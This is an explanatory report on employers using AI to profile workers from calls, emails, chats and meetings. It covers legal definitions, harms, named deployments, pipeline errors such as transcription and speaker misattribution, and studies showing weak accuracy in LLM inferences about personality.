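# Harms of automated profiling from workplace communication data: consent, accuracy and effects on how people are represented

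## What is profiling from workplace communication, and who does it?

Profiling from workplace communication is the use of software to draw conclusions about workers from what they say and write on the job. The software analyzes phone calls, emails, messages in chat services such as Slack, and video meetings, which many firms now record with an AI notetaker (software that joins or records a meeting, transcribes it and summarizes it). The conclusions range from how well someone handled a customer to whether they seem anxious, might resign soon or bully their staff. Employers have kept records like these for decades, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it cheap to analyze all of them.

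How common this is depends heavily on the country. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about software that does part of a manager's job, including tools that track the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". In the survey, 55% of US firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. These figures date from February 2025 and cover more than profiling, because the OECD also counted tools that don't use AI and tools that only collect data.

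### What the words mean

The usual legal definition of profiling comes from Article 4(4) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It covers any automated processing of personal data that serves to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, and the examples in the article include performance at work, health, reliability and behaviour. British law has the same wording, as the UK data protection regulator explains in the ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*

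*Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of European data protection regulators, breaks the definition into three elements. The processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate something about a person. Human involvement does not necessarily take processing outside the definition, so a manager who looks over an AI score before settling a bonus is still working from a profile. Group statistics, such as the number of emails a sales department sends each week, fall outside the definition unless someone draws a conclusion about an individual, such as which salesperson is about to quit.

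That estimate is an inference, a conclusion about a person that is not stated in the data. A worker who emails "I'm off sick on Friday" has disclosed something about their health, but software that classifies them as depressed because of late replies and short messages is making an inference. The Working Party calls inferences "new" personal data because the person never provided them. A worker can remember every message they typed and still not know what their employer has inferred from those messages.

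Some inferences are about traits, which are lasting tendencies, and others are about states, which are passing conditions. Someone who writes curtly on the afternoon the servers fail is probably stressed, which is a state, while someone who is curt with everybody all year may be low in agreeableness, which is a trait. It is hard to tell from one bad meeting whether curtness reflects a trait or a state.

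Psychologists mostly describe traits with the Big Five:

- openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences),
- conscientiousness (being organised and following through),
- extraversion,
- agreeableness,
- neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood).

The standard way to measure them is self-report, in which people answer a questionnaire about themselves.

A profile can cause allocative or representational harm to the person it describes. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, pay, a promotion or some other good, as when a call-centre worker gets a smaller bonus because software mistook a flat voice for an unfriendly one. Representational harm comes from how a system describes a person or group, whether or not a decision follows. If automatic meeting summaries keep calling the same engineer "defensive", colleagues may start to treat that engineer as difficult long before the description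 affects their pay.

Both terms come from research on fairness in machine learning; *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits them to Barocas and others in 2017. In that literature the victims are usually social groups. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition about systems that show some groups in a worse light than others, demean them or fail to recognise that they exist. The definition in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) applies more easily to a single worker, since it covers "someone" described in a negative or unfair way because of their identity. That paper also notes that such harms often contribute to allocative ones but can do damage in their own right. For workplace profiles, a wider definition that also covers anyone the software describes inaccurately is more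 useful. Corvi and colleagues leave some room for this, because they think harmful descriptions entrench social hierarchies, including local ones such as those inside a workplace.

### Before language models

Attempts to infer personality from text are older than LLMs. Since the late 1990s, academic psychologists have used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts English words into categories such as negative emotion or references to other people. They look for correlations between those categories and self-reported traits. *How to Assess Personality Using AI*, in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, reports, for example, that negative-emotion words correlate with neuroticism, mentions of other people with extraversion, and swearing with low agreeableness. A profile typically needs a few thousand words per person. Software that scored the sentiment of calls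 and meetings as positive or negative also predates LLMs, as do keyword filters that searched email for forbidden phrases.

The article also describes Athena, a company that trains executive assistants and matches them with clients. Athena combined the old dictionary with newer AI to derive Big Five profiles of both sides from recordings of their meetings, and used these to guide the matching and predict which pairings would break up. One finding was that clients open to new experiences do well with assistants high in neuroticism. That may be true, or it may be a chance result of testing many pairings at once, a risk the article raises. The article adds that such assessments "aren't currently widely implemented".

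### Four uses

Employers mostly use these inferences to score individuals, report the mood of groups, flag suspected problems, or build an agent that writes or speaks as the worker. These uses differ in who holds the data, who can see the result, and how much anyone outside the vendor knows about them.

Scoring is the best-documented form of this profiling. In October 2026 the Guardian reported a whistleblower's claims about Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, along with the firm's reply (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). According to the whistleblower, an OpenAI system records staff's calls with clients and assesses more than 50 aspects of each one, and managers use the resulting pass and fail scores to analyse performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the monitoring affects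 dozens of staff, had begun only a couple of months earlier, and is partly intended to find ways to raise sales.

The company has disputed the word "dystopian" more than the facts. It confirms that AI lets it review all customer conversations, and it describes the system as a support tool for coaching rather than a decision-maker. It also told Rose that nobody had lodged a formal complaint and that a recent staff survey contained no negative mention of the system. Because the system is so new, this is weak evidence that staff are content with it. The monitoring and its full coverage are established, but the 50 criteria and the pass marks rest on the whistleblower's account, and the claim of better service comes from the company. It is also unclear whether the system infers anything about mood or personality. A criterion could be as simple as whether the adviser checked the caller's address.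 The company says it keeps empathy "at the heart" of its support, which suggests that some criteria concern manner, but that is a guess. Either way, the system carries out profiling under Article 4(4) because it evaluates performance at work.

Profiling from workplace communication appears routine in larger call centres. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of the people they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives say the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. The employer holds the recordings and managers see the scores, but workers cannot see the scoring criteria.

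Scoring can also be a by-product of something else, as at Cognizant, a global IT services company. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar, said in 2026 that the company had generated about $200 million of extra sales pipeline (possible deals, not revenue) by running AI over its "systems, emails, meetings, chats, everything else". Outlook Business' *Employee Emails, Meetings, Chats* says the platform builds digital representations of client accounts, so the main subject of the profile is a customer. But Cognizant also uses the platform to match employees to projects by their actual work and contributions. This looks like profiling of workers, since the Working Party lists a person's ability to perform a task among the things profiles predict.

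It is unclear how much chat data goes into those staffing decisions. Despite its title, SightsIn Plus' *Cognizant AI Tool Replaces Resumes with Real-World Chat Data* (2026) says only that staffing managers query the system about project contributions and past experience. The $200 million is a marketing figure. Cognizant's *Start with an outcome, we’ll build the system to deliver it* repeats it without explaining how the company separated these deals from ones its salespeople would have found anyway. An earlier Cognizant press release (2025) describes the platform, built by the startup Workfabric AI, as turning the way teams work into context for AI agents, and this description does not limit its use to sales.

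Vendors and consultants most often talk about using profiling to report a group's mood, which they call employee listening. The software runs sentiment analysis over Slack and email and shows the human resources department (HR) whether a team's tone is rising or falling. The employer holds the messages, HR or senior management sees the result, and the people who wrote the messages may never hear of it. In *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner says that such a tool can flag a drop in tone but cannot show whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Anna Tavis of New York University expects managers to go into check-ins with something like a "data dashboard of all of the team". These are statements from people who study or advise on the tools, not evidence from a named deployment with a known error rate. Until such evidence exists, claims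 about how well the software works at any particular company should be treated as marketing.

Flagging means searching everyone's messages for signs of a specific problem. *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026) describes LLM tools that scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. A keyword filter catches only listed words, but these tools are supposed to weigh tone, context and patterns that recur over thousands of conversations. Smarsh and Global Relay are among the companies selling them, though it has not yet been shown that they reliably find bullies. The employer holds the archive here too, but the result is a name that goes to whoever in HR or compliance reviews the alerts, and the person named may be the last to find out.

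Some profiles are built to imitate a worker rather than judge them, so that an AI agent can write or speak as that person. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, built such profiles for 20 volunteers at one large organisation. Each volunteer exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats and processed them through an application on their own laptop. OpenAI's o1 model looked for evidence of 23 aspects of communication style, such as talkativeness or humour, and rated the person on 92 questionnaire items. The researchers chose a questionnaire about communication because the Big Five personality traits, though stable, describe how people talk less directly. Participants then saw every rating beside their own and could check the quotations behind it. This was an experiment rather than a product in daily use, and the researchers chose to give participants that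 control. Organisations routinely keep transcripts and chat logs, as the paper points out, so an employer could presumably build the same profile without asking. Once an agent is running, every colleague it messages sees its imitation of the worker.

### The case for the tools

The strongest argument for this profiling is that it could help detect bullying, which HR often learns about late or never. Dunham cites an April 2026 Harris Poll of more than 1,300 US workers in which six in ten said they currently had a toxic boss and two-thirds said they had left a job because of one. Christopher To of Rutgers University told Dunham that software is better than human observers at following a manager's conduct across years and many subordinates, and that it covers private exchanges nobody else witnesses. But it misses everything that happens face to face, and it can misclassify a joke between friends,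 or a manager setting a legitimate limit, as abuse. To would use it as "first case triage", with people reviewing what it finds.

The argument is weaker for burnout. A more negative tone in a team's messages might well be an early sign of overwork, and a manager who notices it early can do more than one who learns of it in an exit interview. But Burton's point also applies here, that someone still has to ask what is wrong.

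Employers also hope to rely less on managers' impressions. A supervisor who samples a few calls a month may happen to hear a worker's worst one, and judging every call reduces that element of luck. Personality questionnaires have a different weakness because they rely on people to describe themselves. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that these tools improved their decisions, and the OECD suggests that workers may benefit from greater consistency. Managers in the United States commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are the opinions of people who use the software, and managers with more information tend to feel better informed whether or not the information is right.

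### "Listening" and "monitoring"

The industry responds to unease about these practices by distinguishing listening to employees from monitoring them. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells software for gathering employee feedback, says that monitoring is often secret and carries penalties, while listening is open, aggregated and never used against anyone. He gives the example of a company that tells staff at a quarterly webinar that it will extract general themes from the online chat.

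The distinction is a good one, but it depends on what the employer does rather than which product it buys. The same model could turn the same chat log into a list of themes or a list of names. "Listening" is accurate only if three things are true.

1. **Disclosure.** Staff need to know what the employer infers as well as what it records. Someone who has agreed to a meeting transcript has not thereby learned that software will estimate their mood.
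2. **Aggregation.** The group has to be big enough to hide its members, and nobody should be able to look underneath the average. A mood score for a team of four is close to a score for each of them. Outsiders usually have to take this on trust: Burger King, for instance, says that the headset assistant it is piloting in 500 restaurants, which detects phrases like "please" and "thank you", helps managers understand service patterns and does not score employees for using them.
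3. **No punitive use.** This has to hold later as well, when budgets are tighter and the data are still there. Twenty-six Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company chose whom to lay off using productivity scores drawn partly from messages and email.

By this test, Co-op Legal Services is monitoring its staff, even if they know about it and the purpose is coaching, because each person's score goes to their manager. Bullying detectors also fail the test, because their purpose is to identify someone so that consequences can follow. The honest defence of them is that some monitoring is justified, which is roughly what the trust researcher Robert Hurley told Dunham. Granger's own advice also makes the distinction hard to maintain. He says employers who want to predict who will perform well, leave or put in extra effort should combine behavioural data, surveys and written comments. An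 employer could do that for whole departments, but predicting who will leave most naturally means making predictions about named people.

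## How does software turn meetings and messages into a profile?

To profile a named worker, software has to capture what people said and wrote, transcribe any speech, work out who said what, select the relevant passages, score them and combine the scores. Each step uses the previous step's output as if it were correct. If a transcript attributes one engineer's outburst to another, later steps will probably not correct the error, and the final score will look as exact as any other.

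Shang and colleagues tested a system called ASPECT on 20 volunteers at one organisation. It is a useful example because the researchers published their questionnaire, scoring rules and the mistakes participants found. Commercial products will differ in the details but need some version of the same steps.

### Capture

A profile can only draw on what the employer's systems store. ASPECT used 90 days of meeting transcripts, group chats and direct messages. Microsoft says that People Skills, a Microsoft 365 service that infers what each worker is good at, uses documents, emails, chats and meetings, but does not currently use activity in other business applications. A salesperson who works mostly in a separate customer database may therefore look less skilled than they are.

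Chat is the easiest material to process because each message already carries its author's account and the time. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had language models estimate what individual users knew about from seven and a half years of one company's Slack messages. The 27 participants had sent between three and 10,819 messages each, with a median of 208. The researchers also tracked channel membership, because people learn from conversations they only read. A profile built this way could partly reflect messages that someone else wrote.

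Most errors at this stage are omissions, and they affect some people more than others. Someone who works from home and types everything leaves a much fuller record than someone who settles things at a colleague's desk.

### Transcription

Speech recognition software turns a recording into words. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested seven speech recognisers on 129 office meetings, using a single microphone in the room. The error rates ranged from 30% to 39%, and from 36% to 50% with added background noise.

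This was a hard test because about 30% of the speech overlapped, and the measure can penalise a transcript for putting two simultaneous sentences in a different but equally valid order. The meetings were also somewhat artificial. Each recording in the research collection lasts about six minutes, and a professional actor steers the conversation, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). Transcription should be more accurate on a video call where everyone wears a headset, but in many real meetings several people talk over each other around one device. Errors are also more common for some speakers than for others.

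Speech recognition software sometimes adds words that nobody said. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators check seven models' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Depending on the model, 21% to 44% of the transcripts contained words with no basis in the audio. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. An earlier study by Koenecke and colleagues, described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading.

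The invented text is often a stock phrase such as "okay", "thank you" or "yeah". Such phrases hardly matter in a summary of what a meeting decided, but they matter more to a tool that looks for courtesy phrases, as Burger King's headset assistant does, because it could credit people with politeness they never showed. For every model that Barański and colleagues tested, more than a quarter of the inventions severely distorted the meaning, according to the language model that graded them.

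### Speaker attribution

To profile people from a transcript, software has to identify who said each sentence. It first groups stretches of speech by voice, under labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and then tries to match each label to a person. When everyone joins a call from their own account, the software takes the names from the accounts. When people share a room, it needs a voiceprint, a numerical record of a voice that can identify its speaker. Microsoft Teams can build one automatically from a user's speech in meetings once the user has opted in, according to Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment*.

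If Teams has no voiceprint for a speaker, it attributes their words to the room or to a numbered speaker. This loses information but avoids crediting one person's words to another. Teams can also name the wrong person, which any participant can flag during the meeting. After the meeting, people can add their own name to an unidentified speaker in the transcript but cannot identify anyone else. These corrections depend on someone reading the transcript and caring enough to fix it.

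Attributing words to speakers adds much more error in some products than in others. Vispute and colleagues measured an error rate of 30% for ElevenLabs' speech recogniser on the words alone. The rate rose to 34% when the words also had to be matched to the right speaker within each meeting, and to 36% when each speaker had to keep the same identity across all 129 meetings. For Deepgram, the same three rates were 32%, 55% and 59%. The recordings contained 12 people, but the closest systems counted 14 and one counted 75.

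A profile covering three months needs those stable identities. If the software splits one worker into six, each fragment holds only part of the evidence, and if it merges two workers, each one's profile includes the other's behaviour. Vispute and colleagues point out that a missing word only leaves a gap, while a misattributed one can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person. Their ranking deserves some caution because they did this work at Foyer, whose system beat the commercial products on the cross-meeting measure. Foyer's system also had an error rate of about 35%, so the general level of error does not depend on the ranking.

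Errors can occur even when the transcript is correct. In a few cases, the language model in ASPECT attributed other speakers' words to the participant, and it occasionally added sentences that nobody had said or written. Shang and colleagues considered these errors mostly superficial. That seems fair for an extra line of filler, but less so for misattribution, because a handful of excerpts can determine a score.

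### Selecting the evidence

Most of what people say at work reveals nothing in particular about them, so the software needs a definite list of things to look for. ASPECT takes its list from the Communication Styles Inventory (CSI), a questionnaire that de Vries, Bakker-Pieper and colleagues (2013), in *The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI)*, developed to describe how people communicate. It covers six broad dimensions:

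- expressiveness,
- preciseness,
- verbal aggressiveness,
- questioningness (roughly, a taste for debate and unusual ideas),
- emotionality,
- impression manipulativeness (using flattery, charm or concealment to get one's way).

Each dimension has four narrower facets. Preciseness, for example, consists of structuredness, thoughtfulness, substantiveness and conciseness. Each facet has four statements, or items, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Shang and colleagues dropped one facet, inscrutableness, because it had measured poorly in earlier research. This left 23 facets and 92 items.

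In the original study of the CSI, every dimension had a reliability above 0.80 out of a maximum of 1, which means that people answered the items within a dimension consistently. But they were answering questions about themselves, so the result doesn't carry over to a language model answering on their behalf.

ASPECT splits the worker's files into batches and searches them for one facet at a time. For each batch, OpenAI's o1 model receives the definition of the facet and its four items, and is told to act as an objective observer and find two to five concrete instances of the behaviour. For each instance, it returns an excerpt of two to five conversational turns and a summary of the situation and the social dynamics. The narrow search is meant to stop the model from forming one overall impression of a person and scoring everything to match. It also lets a reader trace each judgement to particular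 words.

The model looks for examples of a behaviour but doesn't count how often the person does the opposite. If someone sends 75 short replies and two very long ones, a search for conciseness will find several good examples, and a separate search for talkativeness may well find some too. One participant complained that the system had rated them as both concise and talkative. Another, assessing the evidence for conciseness, wanted to know how many short messages there had been for every long one. Shang and colleagues suggest that future versions also search for counter-evidence.

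### Scoring

The paper traces the scoring of one item, "I sometimes toss bizarre ideas into a group discussion", which belongs to the facet unconventionality. The search for that facet had found several brainstorming sessions in which the person proposed new workflow automations and experimental ways of integrating features. In a separate request, the model received the item and this evidence and returned a rating of 4 out of 5. Its rationale was that the user "repeatedly suggests unconventional ideas", which fits the habit of throwing unexpected suggestions into a discussion.

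The rationale has the merit of being specific enough to dispute. The item is about bizarre ideas, but the evidence is about new ones, and proposing an automation is fairly normal in a brainstorming session. A colleague who had been in the room might have given a 2. The rationale makes a high score look reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer a 4 to a 3.

The same excerpts also determine the ratings of the other three unconventionality items, such as "I often say unexpected things". This keeps the scores within a facet consistent, but one misread passage can distort all four. A participant objected that one example of worry should not have raised every item about worry to 5.

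People Skills uses a language model to assign each worker the skills from the organisation's fixed list that most closely match their profile and activity. Microsoft gives the example of a user who writes a document on front-end development, which is programming the parts of software that people see. The system might tag that user with web development, or with the programming tools React or Angular. Someone could presumably be tagged with Angular without having used it.

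### When the software finds nothing

If the search finds no examples of a facet, ASPECT gives the person a low score on it by default. If it finds no examples of angriness, for instance, it gives the item "I tend to snap at people when I get annoyed" a 1. This is sensible for angry outbursts, because three months of messages without one are decent evidence that someone doesn't snap at colleagues, at least not in writing. Two participants said that their low anger score was right.

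The same rule works badly for thoughts and feelings. The CSI facet "defensiveness" concerns how much criticism hurts someone, but one participant said that comments affected them and they didn't show it in writing. The pipeline scored this facet 1.8 points lower on average than participants scored themselves. Participants also found facets with a middling score but no evidence, so the system did not always follow its rule.

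Watanabe and Ishimaru's system has a similar flaw. Its prompt defines three levels of knowledge, and the lowest, "Unknown", applies when there is too little evidence that the person knows something. A database expert who never has to explain databases on Slack could therefore get the same rating as a colleague who knows nothing about them.

Default scores can also make a profiling system look better at detecting traits than it is. Most people rate themselves low on anger, so a system that assigns a 1 whenever it finds no evidence of anger will often match their self-ratings, even for employees whose messages it has never received.

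### Combining the scores

ASPECT averages the four items into a facet score, then averages the facets into a dimension score. If the rating for bizarre ideas should have been 2 rather than 4, correcting it would lower the unconventionality facet by half a point and the questioningness dimension by only an eighth of a point. Averaging works well when errors are independent, because those that are too high tend to offset those that are too low, but the errors here are not independent. If the same misread excerpts raised all four items by two points, unconventionality would be two points too high and questioningness half a point too high.

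Errors in individual profiles can also cancel out across a workforce, making the overall picture accurate even when individual profiles are wrong. Microsoft warns in *AI transparency in People Skills* that its models may misinterpret a user's role or activity, and says it aims for the system to be "accurate in aggregate". That may be enough to decide whether a firm of 5,000 needs more data analysts, but managers can also see the inferred skills of individual team members. Microsoft says it did not design the service for performance management or decisions about promotion and pay, but it lets each organisation's administrators decide how to use the data.

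### How closely did the profiles match?

Shang and colleagues compared ASPECT's ratings with the participants' own ratings of how they communicate at work. The 20 participants were each rated on 92 items, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings.

The two ratings were identical in 23.8% of pairs. Choosing one of the five ratings at random would produce a match about 20% of the time.

The mean absolute error, or the average size of the gap between the two ratings, was 1.39 points. If people's self-ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a program that answered 3 every time without reading any messages would be off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points equally often. Its average error would be 1.2 points, which is lower than ASPECT's. This comparison only illustrates scale, because real self-ratings are not evenly spread. Few people strongly agree that they have humiliated someone in front of a crowd, for example,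 so always answering 3 would do badly on an item like that.

The remaining overall measures are more favorable to the system. Weighted kappa adjusts for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. ASPECT scored 0.34, which researchers usually call fair. The within-person correlation compares how the model and the participant ranked the 92 items, from least to most true of that person. It averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 the same order. A program that always answered 3 could not achieve this, so the model was picking up something real about how people communicate.

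Part of that correlation may come from traits most workers share, though. Nearly everyone at work is more organised than insulting, so a description of a generic polite office worker would also match most people's high and low self-ratings to some extent. An employer who wants to compare workers needs to know whether people who rate themselves higher on a dimension also get higher scores from the model. This table shows the correlation between the two by dimension, from highest to lowest.

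| Dimension | Correlation across people | Average over-rating (+) or under-rating (−) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | 0.48 | +0.99 | 1.02 |
| Verbal aggressiveness | 0.39 | −0.40 | 0.59 |
| Questioningness | 0.26 | +0.23 | 0.74 |
| Emotionality | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.74 |
| Preciseness | 0.18 | +1.69 | 1.69 |
| Impression manipulativeness | −0.03 | −0.47 | 0.82 |

In a sample of 20, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the correlation for expressiveness did. Correlations for individual facets were often close to zero. On this evidence, the system can do little more than roughly distinguish talkative people from quiet ones. Their colleagues could presumably do that too.

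The bias is largest for preciseness. Its average error equals its average over-rating, so the model rated practically everyone as more precise than they rated themselves. Shang and colleagues suggest that this is due to the default scores and to people editing and structuring what they write at work. Editing is the more convincing explanation, because a low default would lower preciseness ratings. The subject matter of work probably contributes too, since one preciseness item is "Conversations with me always involve some important topic" and most recorded meetings have an agenda.

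Self-reports can be wrong too, and some participants changed theirs after seeing the excerpts. The 1.39 figure therefore measures disagreement between two fallible sources and doesn't show which was wrong. The sample was also small and leaned towards technical staff. The model, o1, dates from 2024, so a current one might well do better.

It is unclear whether more data would make these profiles more accurate. Watanabe and Ishimaru asked participants to rate their own knowledge of skills from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with estimates from seven language models. The average error ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. Only the two Gemini models did better than answering 50 every time, which would give an average error of about 26 points if the self-ratings were evenly spread. These figures may understate the error, because participants rated only skills that the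 software had already extracted from the logs, so skills it missed entirely were not counted.

Errors tended to be large for people who had sent very few messages. Among people who had sent more, accuracy did not reliably improve with volume, even when one person had sent ten times as many messages as another. Watanabe and Ishimaru think this is partly because so many Slack messages are acknowledgements, small talk and scheduling. An employer who collects more chat to improve a poor profile may not get a better one.

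### What participants said went wrong

When Shang and colleagues showed participants their profiles, the objections fell into five groups.

- Some behaviour never reached the data. One participant's team chats informally for about five minutes before anyone starts recording, so the model saw only the formal part of the meeting.
- The model mistook a role for a trait. A participant explained that their apparent "worry" was the risk management expected of a project manager, not personal anxiety.
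- The model took sarcasm literally. It treated a sarcastic remark about "dirty green walls" as a sign of sentimentality.
- The participant and the model disagreed about what an item meant. One item asks whether seeing others cry brings the person close to tears, but the model had scored emotion in general.
- The evidence was misattributed or cherry-picked. One participant had hosted a meeting and found other people's comments credited to them.

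These are the participants' own explanations, and people have reasons to reject unflattering descriptions of themselves. A project manager who talks about risk all day may also worry a lot. But most of the complaints are specific enough to check against the original conversation, and they suggest which problems better software could solve. A stronger model should recognise more sarcasm and follow the wording of an item more closely, and better speaker attribution would help the meeting host.

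No model can recover a conversation that nobody recorded, and mistaking a person's role for a personality trait is nearly as hard to correct. One participant said of their high score for dominance, "Swap in any teammate in these meetings and they'd also look dominant." To test that, the software would have to compare the participant with other people who had run the same kind of meeting, so the employer would have to profile them too.

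## How accurate are inferences about personality and emotion?

ASPECT's ratings agreed only weakly with its volunteers' own ratings, but 20 people at one organisation are too few to support firm conclusions. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly had similar results. Software that analyses ordinary text or speech usually estimates personality a little better than chance, which is not accurate enough for a decision about one person. The evidence that software can infer emotion is weaker still, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

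"Accuracy" can mean several things. A score may be reliable, meaning that it comes out the same each time the software runs. It may match what people report about themselves, or what an observer would say about them. Or it may predict how well they do their job, which is usually what an employer wants to know. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest, so a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" means little unless the vendor says which measure it refers to.

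### Does the software give the same answer twice?

Härtel twice asked Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, to rate the Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence of people from their LinkedIn profiles, using the same 406 profiles each time. The two sets of ratings correlated at up to 0.81 for the traits that are easiest to see from outside, but as low as 0.31 for less visible traits, so a person's score on those would depend heavily on which set an employer used.

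Averaging several runs of an AI model makes its ratings of people much more reliable. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) covers 363 people who took part in short online group discussions, modelled on the exercises that employers set for job candidates. Software transcribed the recordings and separated the speakers, as a workplace profiler would, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each person. The average of four runs had a reliability of 0.75 to 0.92. The Spearman–Brown formula, which can estimate the reliability of a single rating from that of an average, gives roughly 0.43 to 0.74 for one run. A product that runs the model only once to save money would have this lower reliability.

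Some models rate personality more consistently than others. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had two models rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users from their posts, ten times each. A single run of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability of at least 0.90 for nearly every trait, while GPT-4o's ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

The two models also agreed with each other. When Marengo and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over two years of posts, the correlations between the models ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. But the combined ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire answers at only 0.13 to 0.23, so agreement between models is poor evidence that either is right. Marengo and colleagues think the models detected real signals of personality, and to some extent they must have, because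 the correlations with self-report are above zero. The models may also have learned similar associations between personality and posts, such as what an extravert writes, because they were trained on much the same text.

When models have less information to work from, they no longer agree about personality. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, asked three models to infer the Big Five from the résumés of 72 students, and the models agreed with each other less than chance would predict. The paper also describes an earlier audit of two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose personality scores could change when only the résumé's template changed.

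### Does it match what people say about themselves?

The usual test of validity is to compare the software's scores with those from a questionnaire. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, did this with interviews of 518 people, who had talked about their previous day and then about difficult or happy experiences. The transcripts were long, averaging almost 3,000 words. The researchers simply asked a model for scores, as most people would with a chatbot, and also fine-tuned one, which means training it further on examples with known answers.

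| Study | Material | People | Model | Correlation with questionnaire or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Härtel | LinkedIn profiles | 406 | Copilot (GPT-4) | 0.20 for openness and extraversion, 0.24 for intelligence |
| *From Tasks to Traits* | Online group discussions | 363 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | 1,214 | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o combined | 0.13 to 0.23 |
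| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | 518 | GPT-5 mini, prompted | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | about 100 in the test set | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | −0.14 to 0.72 |

The numbers are low in every row except the last. GPT-5 mini was also off by more than 1.4 points on average for conscientiousness and agreeableness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhu (2025) had already tested four models on interviews from the same collection, with similarly weak results, so the problem was not limited to one model.

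Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaires. Marengo and Zhu both used very short ones, with two questions per trait, and measurement error in the questionnaire scores lowers the correlation. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For extraversion in the Facebook study, that gives 0.23/√0.70, or about 0.27. The correction raises the whole range from 0.13–0.23 to 0.18–0.31, which is still low.

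People weren't much better at the task either. In *From Tasks to Traits*, trained raters read 100 of the group discussion transcripts, four raters to each, and judged the same traits. For most traits, the model's scores were closer to the test results than the raters' scores were. This counts in the software's favour, since a manager forming an impression from a meeting may do no better. It also suggests that a short discussion reveals little about personality to either software or people.

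The fine-tuned model in the last row appears much more accurate than the others on two traits, with scores of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. But it failed on openness in both of its training runs, and for extraversion it scored 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other. An employer probably could not expect anything like 0.72. The participants came from five separate studies, including one of firefighters, one of people with multiple sclerosis and one of first-year students, and the interview questions differed between studies. If average conscientiousness differed too, a model could score well just by detecting which group a participant belonged to. That would not help an employer compare firefighters at the same station.

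This is a guess, but another result fits it. When Zhu and colleagues trained a simpler system on the same interviews, more examples did not help. The average correlation was 0.31 after training on 82 people and 0.27 after training on 414. A system needs few examples to learn to tell firefighters from students, but it would probably need many to learn the subtle signs of a trait.

The traits that software detected most easily differed between studies. Openness and extraversion were the easiest to detect from LinkedIn profiles and Facebook posts, but in the fine-tuning study conscientiousness was the easiest and openness the hardest. An employer can't assume that a tool validated on one kind of text will detect the same traits in another.

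Personality seems to be much easier to infer when people talk freely about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven models recordings of people saying whatever came into their heads and short daily video diaries. Without training for the task, the models produced scores that agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them. The average of all seven models' scores performed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

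The best result so far for the technology was published in a good journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, but it has limits that the headlines left out. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the study covered just over 160 people and compared the models with friends and family using figures from earlier research, not a direct test.

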